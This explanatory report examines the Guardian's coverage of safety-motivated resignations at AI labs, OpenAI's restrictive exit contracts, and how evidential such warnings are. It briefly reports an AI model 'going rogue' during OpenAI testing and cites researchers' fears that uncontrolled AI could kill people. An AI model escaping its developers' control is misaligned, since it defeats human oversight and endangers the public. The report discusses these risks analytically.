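# The Guardian's reporting on AI lab resignations and whistleblowers

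## What the Guardian published and what lay behind it

In May and June 2024 the Guardian, a British daily newspaper, and the Observer, then its Sunday sister paper, covered departures and protests at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Two leaders of its safety research resigned in the same week. Reporters then learned that exit contracts kept former staff from criticising the company. In June a group of current and former employees of AI labs (companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the technology's risks. In February 2026 the Guardian published an editorial on safety staff leaving the labs. This report bases its description of the articles on their bylines, dates and subjects and on independent sources that mention them. Its account of the events draws on OpenAI's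 announcements and other outlets.

### OpenAI and the Superalignment team

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit business to raise capital, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The board was responsible for the mission and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Most directors were independent and held no equity. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, turned OpenAI into a business worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from a trial that year.

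In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave their reasons in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Labs were steering their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Sutskever and Leike expected that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They thought such systems might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

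Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. This required a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, using AI systems to help assess other AI systems. The team would then search the resulting model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and check that its methods caught them. The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

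### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Four months later, on 17 November 2023, the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) said this was because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever was one of the directors who made the decision. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Sutskever also apologised publicly for his part in the removal. Altman returned within days. Sutskever and the independent directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman said he and Sutskever were still discussing how Sutskever could continue to work at the company.

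The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Along with the summary, the board announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

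The people who had removed Altman continued to give their side of the story. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that safety played no part. More testimony came in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI over its turn to profit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, answered "Not always" when asked whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023, and Sutskever testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings as a leader for more than a year, according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting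 scars*. The verdict did not resolve these claims, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

In the spring of 2024 most of that testimony was still two years away. The public knew that Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped to fire the chief executive, had recanted, and had then largely dropped out of view. When he and Leike both left in the same week in mid-May, the obvious question for reporters was whether this was the November dispute again. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team less than a year into its planned four. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported for the business magazine Fortune that by 28 May Altman was announcing a new safety group, which he would lead and which had the same charge as the old one.

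### The articles and who broke the news

The Guardian's coverage began with *OpenAI putting ‘shiny products’ above safety, says departing researcher* (Dan Milmo, 2024), which reported Leike's criticism of the company in the Observer. Three further pieces extend the coverage to 2026.

| Date | Byline | Subject | Who made the news public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dan Milmo (Observer) | Leike's criticism of OpenAI | Leike, in posts on X |
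| May 2024 | Alex Hern (TechScape newsletter) | The departures from OpenAI | The departing researchers |
| 4 June 2024 | Nick Robins-Early | The open letter on the right to warn | The signatories |
| 15 February 2026 | Editorial | Departures of safety staff | Not applicable (opinion) |

The last column matters when deciding how much weight to give the articles. A follow-up report is a news story based on a public statement or another outlet's finding. An original disclosure makes something public for the first time, because the outlet's own reporters obtained the documents or persuaded the sources to talk. By these definitions, the three Guardian pieces of 2024 are follow-up reports. Leike posted his criticism himself, the signatories released their own letter, and Vox, an American news site, uncovered the exit contracts through its own reporting.

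Fortune published another original disclosure the same week. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, but the public didn't know whether it had kept the pledge. A half-dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that amount. One of them added that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant an equal share each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The sources' anonymity is a weakness. However, several people agreeing on the main point is stronger support than Leike's posts, which were one person's account.

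A case from October 2026 shows how quickly follow-up reports multiply. David Robinson, who had worked on OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and explained why in an Atlantic essay published on 3 October. Bloomberg wrote a story about the essay, and the next day India's Deccan Chronicle ran it as *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The Pakistani daily The News International published its own version, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), which included OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. These reports all relied on one witness, though a reader who saw them all might take them for mounting evidence.

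Follow-up reports are still useful because a general newspaper reaches people who don't follow AI researchers on X, where Leike posted. Its reporters can also ask the company for a reply and put a researcher's statement next to other facts. The standfirst of Milmo's article, for example, noted that Leike had quit days after the launch of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, observe that technology debates often start on social media, where experts outpace the press, but that whistleblowers such as Edward Snowden and Christopher Wylie still relied on conventional news media to reach a wider public. The Guardian published the first of Snowden's disclosures on mass surveillance in 2013, and the Observer published Wylie's account of how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data in 2018. Both were original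 disclosures, and the OpenAI coverage of 2024 did not try to match them.

### Research on how the press frames AI

AI insiders who quit and then gave warnings were already familiar in British newspapers before 2024. In a blog post, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) informally surveyed about 200 UK newspaper articles from 2007 to 2023 and found a surge in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, quit Google and began to speak of existential risk. Larger studies have since counted what newspapers emphasise in their AI coverage.

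Only Nguyen and Hekman's study certainly includes the Guardian. They collected 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021, of which 1,249 came from the Guardian, 701 from Gizmodo, 694 from Wired and 454 from the New York Times. Software grouped the articles into 14 clusters by their characteristic words, and the researchers labelled the clusters as frames, meaning the aspect of AI that a story emphasises. Two people checked a random sample of 210 articles by hand and agreed with the software on the frame in 90% of cases. The largest frame was robots in culture, with 691 articles. The governance frame grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Over half of all articles mentioned a data risk, most often bias.

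The tone became more negative over the decade. On the study's sentiment scale, the Guardian averaged −0.02 and the New York Times −0.15, while Wired averaged 0.08 and Gizmodo 0.32. These gaps are small compared with the variation between individual articles (standard deviations of 0.81 to 1.2), so they are weak evidence that the Guardian is hostile to AI. The study is also dated. It ends a year and a half before ChatGPT, and its four risk categories (bias, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation) do not cover the worry that a lab is careless with a dangerous technology.

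The newer *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) does cover the months in question. It uses English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify the harms each article described and sort them into seven categories, and its sorting matched human labels well on a test sample of 300. This left 12,385 articles with at least one negative impact. In the British ones, the most common category was misuse by malicious actors (38.0% of articles), then social, economic and environmental harm (36.8%). Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 21.2% and misinformation in 18.4%. Failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, the category closest to the Superalignment team's work, were not among the leading topics overall.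 They were most prominent in Israel, but appeared in only 21.4% of articles there.

The analysis has two limitations. Dead links and paywalls cut the collection from 178,172 articles to 31,252 before it began. The categories describe what AI does to people, so a story about a researcher who resigns over a company's priorities would be counted under whatever harm it mentioned, or left out.

A common complaint about stories of this kind is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others saw headlines about present problems such as discrimination or misinformation, and others read about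 benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised fear of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about present harms, according to the university's release on AlphaGalileo, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. This is decent evidence that such stories don't distract readers from present harms, but the experiments did not test whether editors with limited space drop stories about those harms to make room for them.

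None of these studies measured coverage of the resignations, so it is still unknown whether the Guardian gave them more or less prominence than its rivals did, or whether its coverage changed any reader's mind.

### The Guardian's contract with OpenAI

On 14 February 2025, OpenAI and Guardian Media Group, the newspaper's publisher, announced a content partnership (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT would show extended summaries of Guardian journalism, with attribution and links, and the Guardian would use ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot, to develop products and tools. Press Gazette reported that the Guardian receives payment under the deal but did not give a sum. The Guardian had announced a partnership in 2024 with ProRata, whose platform lets AI services attribute search results and share revenue with content owners, according to Engadget's *The Guardian is the latest news organization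 to partner with OpenAI*.

Such contracts had become common by then. News Corp, the Financial Times and Dotdash Meredith all signed with OpenAI within a few weeks in spring 2024, according to CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024), published the same month as the resignations. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) puts the number of licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies at about 280 by April 2026, and the reported value of News Corp's deal at more than $250 million.

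The Guardian's journalists have a conflict of interest because they report on a company that pays their employer, and an editor might soften or decline a story to protect that income. The simplest form of this suspicion does not apply to the three 2024 articles, which all appeared at least eight months before the deal was announced. The editorial of February 2026 appeared a year and a day after the announcement, so the contract did not keep the subject of safety departures out of the paper. The Atlantic, which announced its own deal with OpenAI in May 2024, also later published Robinson's essay. These examples are thin evidence that such deals leave coverage unaffected, because readers cannot see the investigations that nobody commissioned. No study appears to have measured whether licensing deals change how a newspaper covers the company that pays it. Publishers without a deal are not always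 neutral either, since the New York Times reports on OpenAI while suing it.

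## Resignation as a warning

A safety-motivated resignation means choosing to leave an AI lab and saying it is because the lab handles the risks of AI badly. People who leave for ordinary reasons, such as starting a company or following colleagues, don't make that criticism, and most say something warm as they go. A dismissal is the employer's choice, so outsiders can't infer from it what the employee believed. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who can act on it. A person can do this without leaving, and many people who leave with a warning disclose nothing.

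Lists of departed staff don't show why each person left. In May 2024 the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, listed seven safety researchers who had left the company within six months. Only Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo had by then blamed OpenAI's approach to risk. OpenAI had fired two others, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. William Saunders answered "no comment" when asked why he quit, Ryan Lowe mentioned new projects, and Sutskever praised the company. Losing seven such people in half a year is a bad sign, since the Superalignment team had only about 20 members, but it doesn't show that all seven were warning of a danger.

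### Sutskever and Leike

Sutskever's departure, which he announced on 14 May 2024, was an ordinary one by the definition above. In his farewell post he said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally.

Many readers did not take the farewell at face value. Lukas Gloor, a commenter whom thezvi quoted, thought that Sutskever had either given in to pressure to be polite or was not especially worried about OpenAI's direction. Sutskever's testimony about Altman at the 2026 trial shows that he had serious complaints which the farewell left out, but not that he left over safety. Eight months after the departure, Nolan (2025) noted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Sutskever had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Yet Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this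 AI doomer moment break the internet*, included him in a tally of "safety-motivated" exits and mass statements. Safety may have been his motive, but that is a guess.

Leike's first announcement said only "I resigned." Outsiders drew opposite conclusions from it. James Miller argued that someone under a non-disclosure agreement who thought OpenAI was heading for disaster would write exactly this. John David Pressman replied, in effect, that someone who knew of an imminent catastrophe would break the agreement.

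On 17 May Leike gave his reasons for resigning in a thread on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and they had reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, robustness against attacks, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society. Most of these areas lay outside his team's work, so his complaint went beyond his own budget. He did not describe any incident or name anyone, and outsiders cannot verify the disagreement from his summary alone.

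Leike's complaint about computing power was more concrete. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made its research harder and harder to finish. This was inside information about a public promise, and it was the part of the thread that other people could check. Fortune's sources later went further, saying that the team never came close to getting the 20% it had been promised.

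Headlines quoted Leike's statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He dated this to "the past years", so he was describing a gradual change that began well before the launch of GPT-4o that week. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture, which suggests he thought the company could still be reformed.

Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety. Any lab could easily say this, and it leaves open whether OpenAI had its priorities wrong. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then published a longer reply, which thezvi thought contained nothing new. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*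 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Spreading safety researchers across a company can bring them closer to the products, but it also left no separate team to claim the promised computing power. Before the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic, a rival lab, to continue the same line of research.

### From a resignation to a danger

Readers who treat a resignation like Leike's as a warning are relying on an argument with four premises:

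1. The person knew the relevant facts.
2. The stated reason is the real one.
3. Leaving was costly.
4. The colleagues who stayed do not know better.

The conclusion is that the lab is probably handling a serious danger badly. Each premise is open to challenge.

A lab employee sees one part of one company, and knowing how to train models does not make anyone an expert on what AI will do to the world. How much this weakens a warning depends on the claim. Leike ran the Superalignment team, so he knew better than almost anyone whether it was short of computing power. His access helped him much less in judging whether OpenAI was on course to control machines smarter than people, because that is a forecast about technology that does not exist yet.

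Leike had lost an internal contest for resources, and people who lose such contests often believe the company made a mistake. Arthur Breitman, another commenter in the collection by thezvi, thought the departures were most likely due to a change of culture and priorities that left teams without staff or processors, rather than to a dangerous model about to be released. But at OpenAI this explanation partly confirms the warning. The company did not give its safety team the computing power it had publicly promised, which is evidence of how it treats safety even if Leike left out of frustration. His next job also fits his stated reason, since he continued the research he said OpenAI had neglected, though he did so at a competitor.

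A resigning researcher's personal sacrifice helps show that their warning is sincere, because people have little reason to give up a fortune to deliver a warning they do not believe. However, a researcher as well known as Leike can find another good job within weeks, and a dramatic exit can bring fame. Sacrifice is also evidence only of sincerity. People sometimes give up a great deal for beliefs that turn out to be false, and a person who leaves without giving anything up may still be right.

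The hardest objection to treating a resignation as a warning is that hundreds of people at OpenAI had access to much of the same information and kept working there. In a large company, a few people will resign in alarm even if the company is careful. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and each has a 0.2% chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year if the lab is careful, and a 1% chance if it is careless. The careful lab will have at least one such resignation in about 86% of years, and the careless lab in practically every year. A resignation by somebody is then only about 1.2 times as likely at the careless lab, so it is almost no evidence of carelessness. A resignation by one particular person, chosen in advance, is five times as likely. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters who leaves. thezvi wrote that, outside Altman and the board, Sutskever and Leike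 were the two people whose departure he would have found most worrying.

Staying doesn't prove confidence either. Employees stay for their salary and shares, because they hope to change the company from inside, or because they think a less careful rival would take the lead. Once the worried employees have left, the calm of those who remain is weaker evidence that the company is safe. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left, as Nolan reported.

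Leike's resignation is good evidence that OpenAI gave safety research less than it had promised, but weak evidence about how dangerous the company's models were.

### Steven Adler and the race between labs

Steven Adler, who had led safety research and programmes at OpenAI, left in late 2024 after four years. He announced his departure on X in January 2025, calling the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment, and that the faster labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time.

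Adler's post fits the definition of a safety-motivated resignation only loosely, because he was mostly describing a trap that all the labs were in. Even a lab that wants to develop AGI responsibly faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up, and this pushes everyone to speed up. He wanted labs to be open about the regulation needed to stop this. The argument requires little inside knowledge, and people outside the labs had made it too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Nolan quoted alongside Adler, called the same competition "a race towards the edge of a cliff". Adler could add that four years of safety work inside a leading lab had left him "pretty terrified" by the pace.

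### Several reasons under one headline

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* grouped the February 2026 departures of five people from three companies, including xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Person | Company | Exit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Resigned | "Interconnected crises", not only AI, and pressure to set aside what matters most |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Resigned | Advertising in ChatGPT |
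| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | xAI | Left on friendly terms, though Musk implied that he had pushed them out | No complaint about safety |
| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI | Fired in January | OpenAI alleged sexual discrimination, which Beiermeister denies |

Tech Brew acknowledged that the reasons varied but still found a common thread in people whose job was to keep AI safe leaving over ethical concerns. That describes at most two of the five. Wu and Ba were co-founders who posted amicable farewells. OpenAI fired Beiermeister, so that departure was not a resignation, though its timing is worth investigating because Beiermeister had earlier opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT.

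Sharma and Hitzig also had little in common. Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research and wrote in a letter to colleagues that "the world is in peril". He said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not say what Anthropic had done wrong. He planned to study poetry. Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, explained her resignation in a New York Times essay. She argued that people had given ChatGPT an "archive of human candor" and that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to break its own rules about using it. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers.

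Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* attributed Sharma's phrase about a world in peril to the departing researchers as a group. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* said the people leaving had built the labs' safety guardrails and used Hitzig as an example. Sharma had written a general lament and Hitzig had made a specific argument about a business model, but a reader of either headline could easily conclude that several insiders had seen signs of a catastrophe.

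The grouping obscures Hitzig's argument in particular, which is the easier of the two to test and act on. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps its promises about ads, and a regulator could enforce them with ordinary consumer and privacy rules. Those rules would not address the risk of extinction, and a reader who rejects talk of extinction might also dismiss the complaint about advertising. The Guardian's editorial on departing safety staff appeared at the end of the same week.

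### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached far more people than any of these. Coxon, 27, had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed that no rival would be as careful.

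There is strong evidence that Coxon meant what he said. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees' shares vest only after six, so he left with none, as he told Axios' *Scoop*. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but he was attacking OpenAI too, so those shares gave him a reason to keep quiet.

It is less clear what Coxon knew. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners in the future. His charge that Anthropic was irresponsible therefore combined a judgment that joining the race is reckless with a prediction about where the race would lead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* interpreted him similarly, noting that he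 had called the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under but had not called it fake.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no documents, no examples and no project that anyone could shut down. She quoted Ian Krietzberg, a correspondent at Puck News, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed nothing that was not already public. Krietzberg's description is accurate, and the Axios headline that called Coxon a whistleblower was not. Forlini still saw some value in Coxon's vagueness, since it might encourage other researchers to speak without feeling they had to prove a case.

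Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, had a different objection. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) called the post a plausible firsthand account of how the labs think, but said that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon and neglected the harm it was already doing. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that Coxon, after three years inside, could report what people at the labs commonly believe but had no special knowledge of how the wider world works. He added that Coxon had not explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing every one of them. Marcus also argued that a decade of such warnings had helped the labs raise money, though the warnings could be true even if they had that effect. Marcus is right to separate Coxon's testimony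 about the labs from his forecast, and the same distinction applies to most of these resignations.

Coxon's case is unusual because colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Their agreement answers much of the objection that those who stay must know better. But their statements support only Coxon's warning, not his charge of irresponsibility, and Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best".

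Hubinger's percentage is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, and it was not news in itself. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Anthropic employees are also not fully independent of one another as witnesses. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, believed Coxon was sincere but argued that many people at the labs, especially at Anthropic, reinforce each other's extreme views. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is harder to discount because it concerns his own field, he is in a position to know, and it makes his employer look worse.

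A large audience does not make a warning better supported. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini. Leike's thread, which contained a claim that was easier to check than Coxon's, drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributed the difference largely to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres during 2026. He also pointed to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. Publicity also helped. Interconnects noted that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted.

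### David Robinson's complaint about method

Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 comes closest to satisfying all four premises. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its framework for assessing dangerous capabilities, and overseen its safety reports, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He criticised the process he had worked on, "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson argued that this had served the company well but becomes too dangerous as models grow more capable, because some failures cannot be repaired.

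He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing as an example. As an alternative, he wanted AI companies to learn from the people who run nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. This description makes a grudge less likely and suggests that hiring better people would not fix the problem.

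Some readers relied on Robinson's character as much as on his argument. In a social media post, Matias (2026), who knows him, called him one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he had met, and said that the day Robinson gives up on solving a problem from the inside is a day to take action. This inference is reasonable for someone who knows Robinson, but a stranger has to judge it secondhand. In either case, it depends on Robinson being right about what OpenAI could have fixed with him there.

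OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Constantin reported that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which gives this answer some support because it shows that the tests could stop a release. But Robinson's example was a failure during testing, which a check at launch comes too late to prevent.

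## Silence by contract

Unlike Robinson, most people who left OpenAI before May 2024 were probably not free to explain their resignations in a national magazine, because they had signed contracts that limited what they could say about the company.

A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing specified information, such as the design of a model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the other party, even if the criticism uses only public information. Suppose a former employee writes, "OpenAI was wrong to dissolve the Superalignment team." Bloomberg had already reported the dissolution, so the sentence doesn't break a non-disclosure agreement, but it does break a non-disparagement agreement because it criticises the company.

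### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", a form of equity that for many was worth more than their salary. Under the papers new employees signed, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days, or the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, which they had already earned. A general release is normally a promise not to sue. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who uncovered the exit papers, found that staff had given this requirement little thought.

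Employees saw the full terms only when they quit. The release banned them for life from criticising OpenAI. It also banned them from revealing that the agreement existed, so they could not explain why they were silent. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses and notes that anyone who broke the agreement was liable for all resulting damages, with no upper limit.

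In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people signed. When one refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI switched from saying it could cancel his equity to saying it could prevent him from selling it, according to the technology blog Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The threat was serious because staff could sell their equity only at occasional sales that OpenAI organised, and the company decided who took part.

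Many employers offer severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise them, and a departing employee who refuses loses only the extra money. OpenAI threatened to take pay that people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called this "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. One person who signed the agreement later received legal advice that a court might not have enforced it, but testing that would have meant risking a lawsuit against OpenAI.

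### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (quoted in Christian, *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*). He refused to sign the exit agreement. Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put it at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family would have had about $350,000 left.

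He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The refusal left him free to tell people about the exit agreement, but he still couldn't reveal OpenAI's secrets because he had accepted a duty of confidentiality when he joined.

Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. He confirmed this in May 2024, after Vox published its first story, and OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. Some later accounts still say he gave up millions. Even so, his refusal to sign is strong evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the money at the time.

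Kokotajlo later helped organise the June open letter and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that forecasts the effects of AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and fully autonomous systems surpass people at everything around the end of 2027. By November 2025 his median estimate for AGI, the date by which he gave it an even chance of arriving, had moved to the 2030s. The Guardian covered the change in *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (Aisha Down, 6 January 2026). He later discussed a follow-up, *AI 2040*, on a podcast from Lawfare, a site about law and national security. As of December 2026, the scenario's main deadline is a year away, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Leaked documents confirmed the exit papers' threat to equity, so his account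 of those papers does not depend on the forecast.

### Leavers with less at stake

Kokotajlo had a fortune at risk and a strong reason to speak. Someone who leaves with $100,000 in vested units and no particular complaint loses nothing today by signing, while refusing could cost them the $100,000 and a lawyer's fees. Someone with a modest complaint might also sign, because few people would read one more critical post about OpenAI. Both would then have promised lifelong silence about a company whose future conduct they cannot foresee.

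Some former employees say that money had little to do with it. One of them later worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, this person wrote that they had signed assuming the agreement could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had never imagined that OpenAI could take back the equity. Other pressures mattered more: ordinary confidentiality, a lab's power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues, and a wish to be a neutral expert rather than a campaigner. Another commenter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit, had accepted a non-disparagement clause with no equity at stake.

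Equity can also discourage criticism even when no contract clause forbids it. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until some time after the company went public. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reported that the shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Ho still said publicly that the leading labs were overvalued, though this could only hurt the price of his own shares and someone more cautious might have kept quiet. Coxon's position was different because he left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested.

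### Who knew about the threat

Vox published its first story on 17 May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Vox asked whether this was a new policy, the company answered only that its statement "reflects reality", according to Christian.

Altman responded on X the next day, confirming that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it and he had not known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He called the episode embarrassing and took responsibility. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He also accepted blame for the delay, in a message that the blogger Hasnain quoted from Vox's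 reporting.

On 22 May Vox published leaked documents signed by executives. Altman had signed incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 that contained provisions for taking back equity. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a separation letter that required the departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

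The documents prove that OpenAI made the threat in writing and that senior executives signed the papers behind it. Kwon's signature is the hardest to explain by ignorance, because the letter stated the condition plainly. Altman's is weaker evidence, because a chief executive may sign long incorporation papers without reading every clause, and even if he knew the company could cancel equity, he may not have known how it was using that power on people who quit. His signature shows that he had the chance to know, and suggests that he did. Vox also found similar exit papers from as late as 29 April 2024, when, by Kwon's rough dating, the team had probably already noticed the problem.

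OpenAI's threat to take back equity kept people quiet if they believed it, so the company had no need to carry it out. Altman's claim that it never did may well be true, but it doesn't answer the main complaint.

Todor Markov, an OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later accused Altman more directly. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov, in a declaration submitted in Musk's lawsuit, accused Altman of lying to employees about his knowledge of OpenAI's practices and his involvement in them. This supports the suspicion about Altman, though it is one person's word and Markov worked for a competitor.

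### The release of former staff

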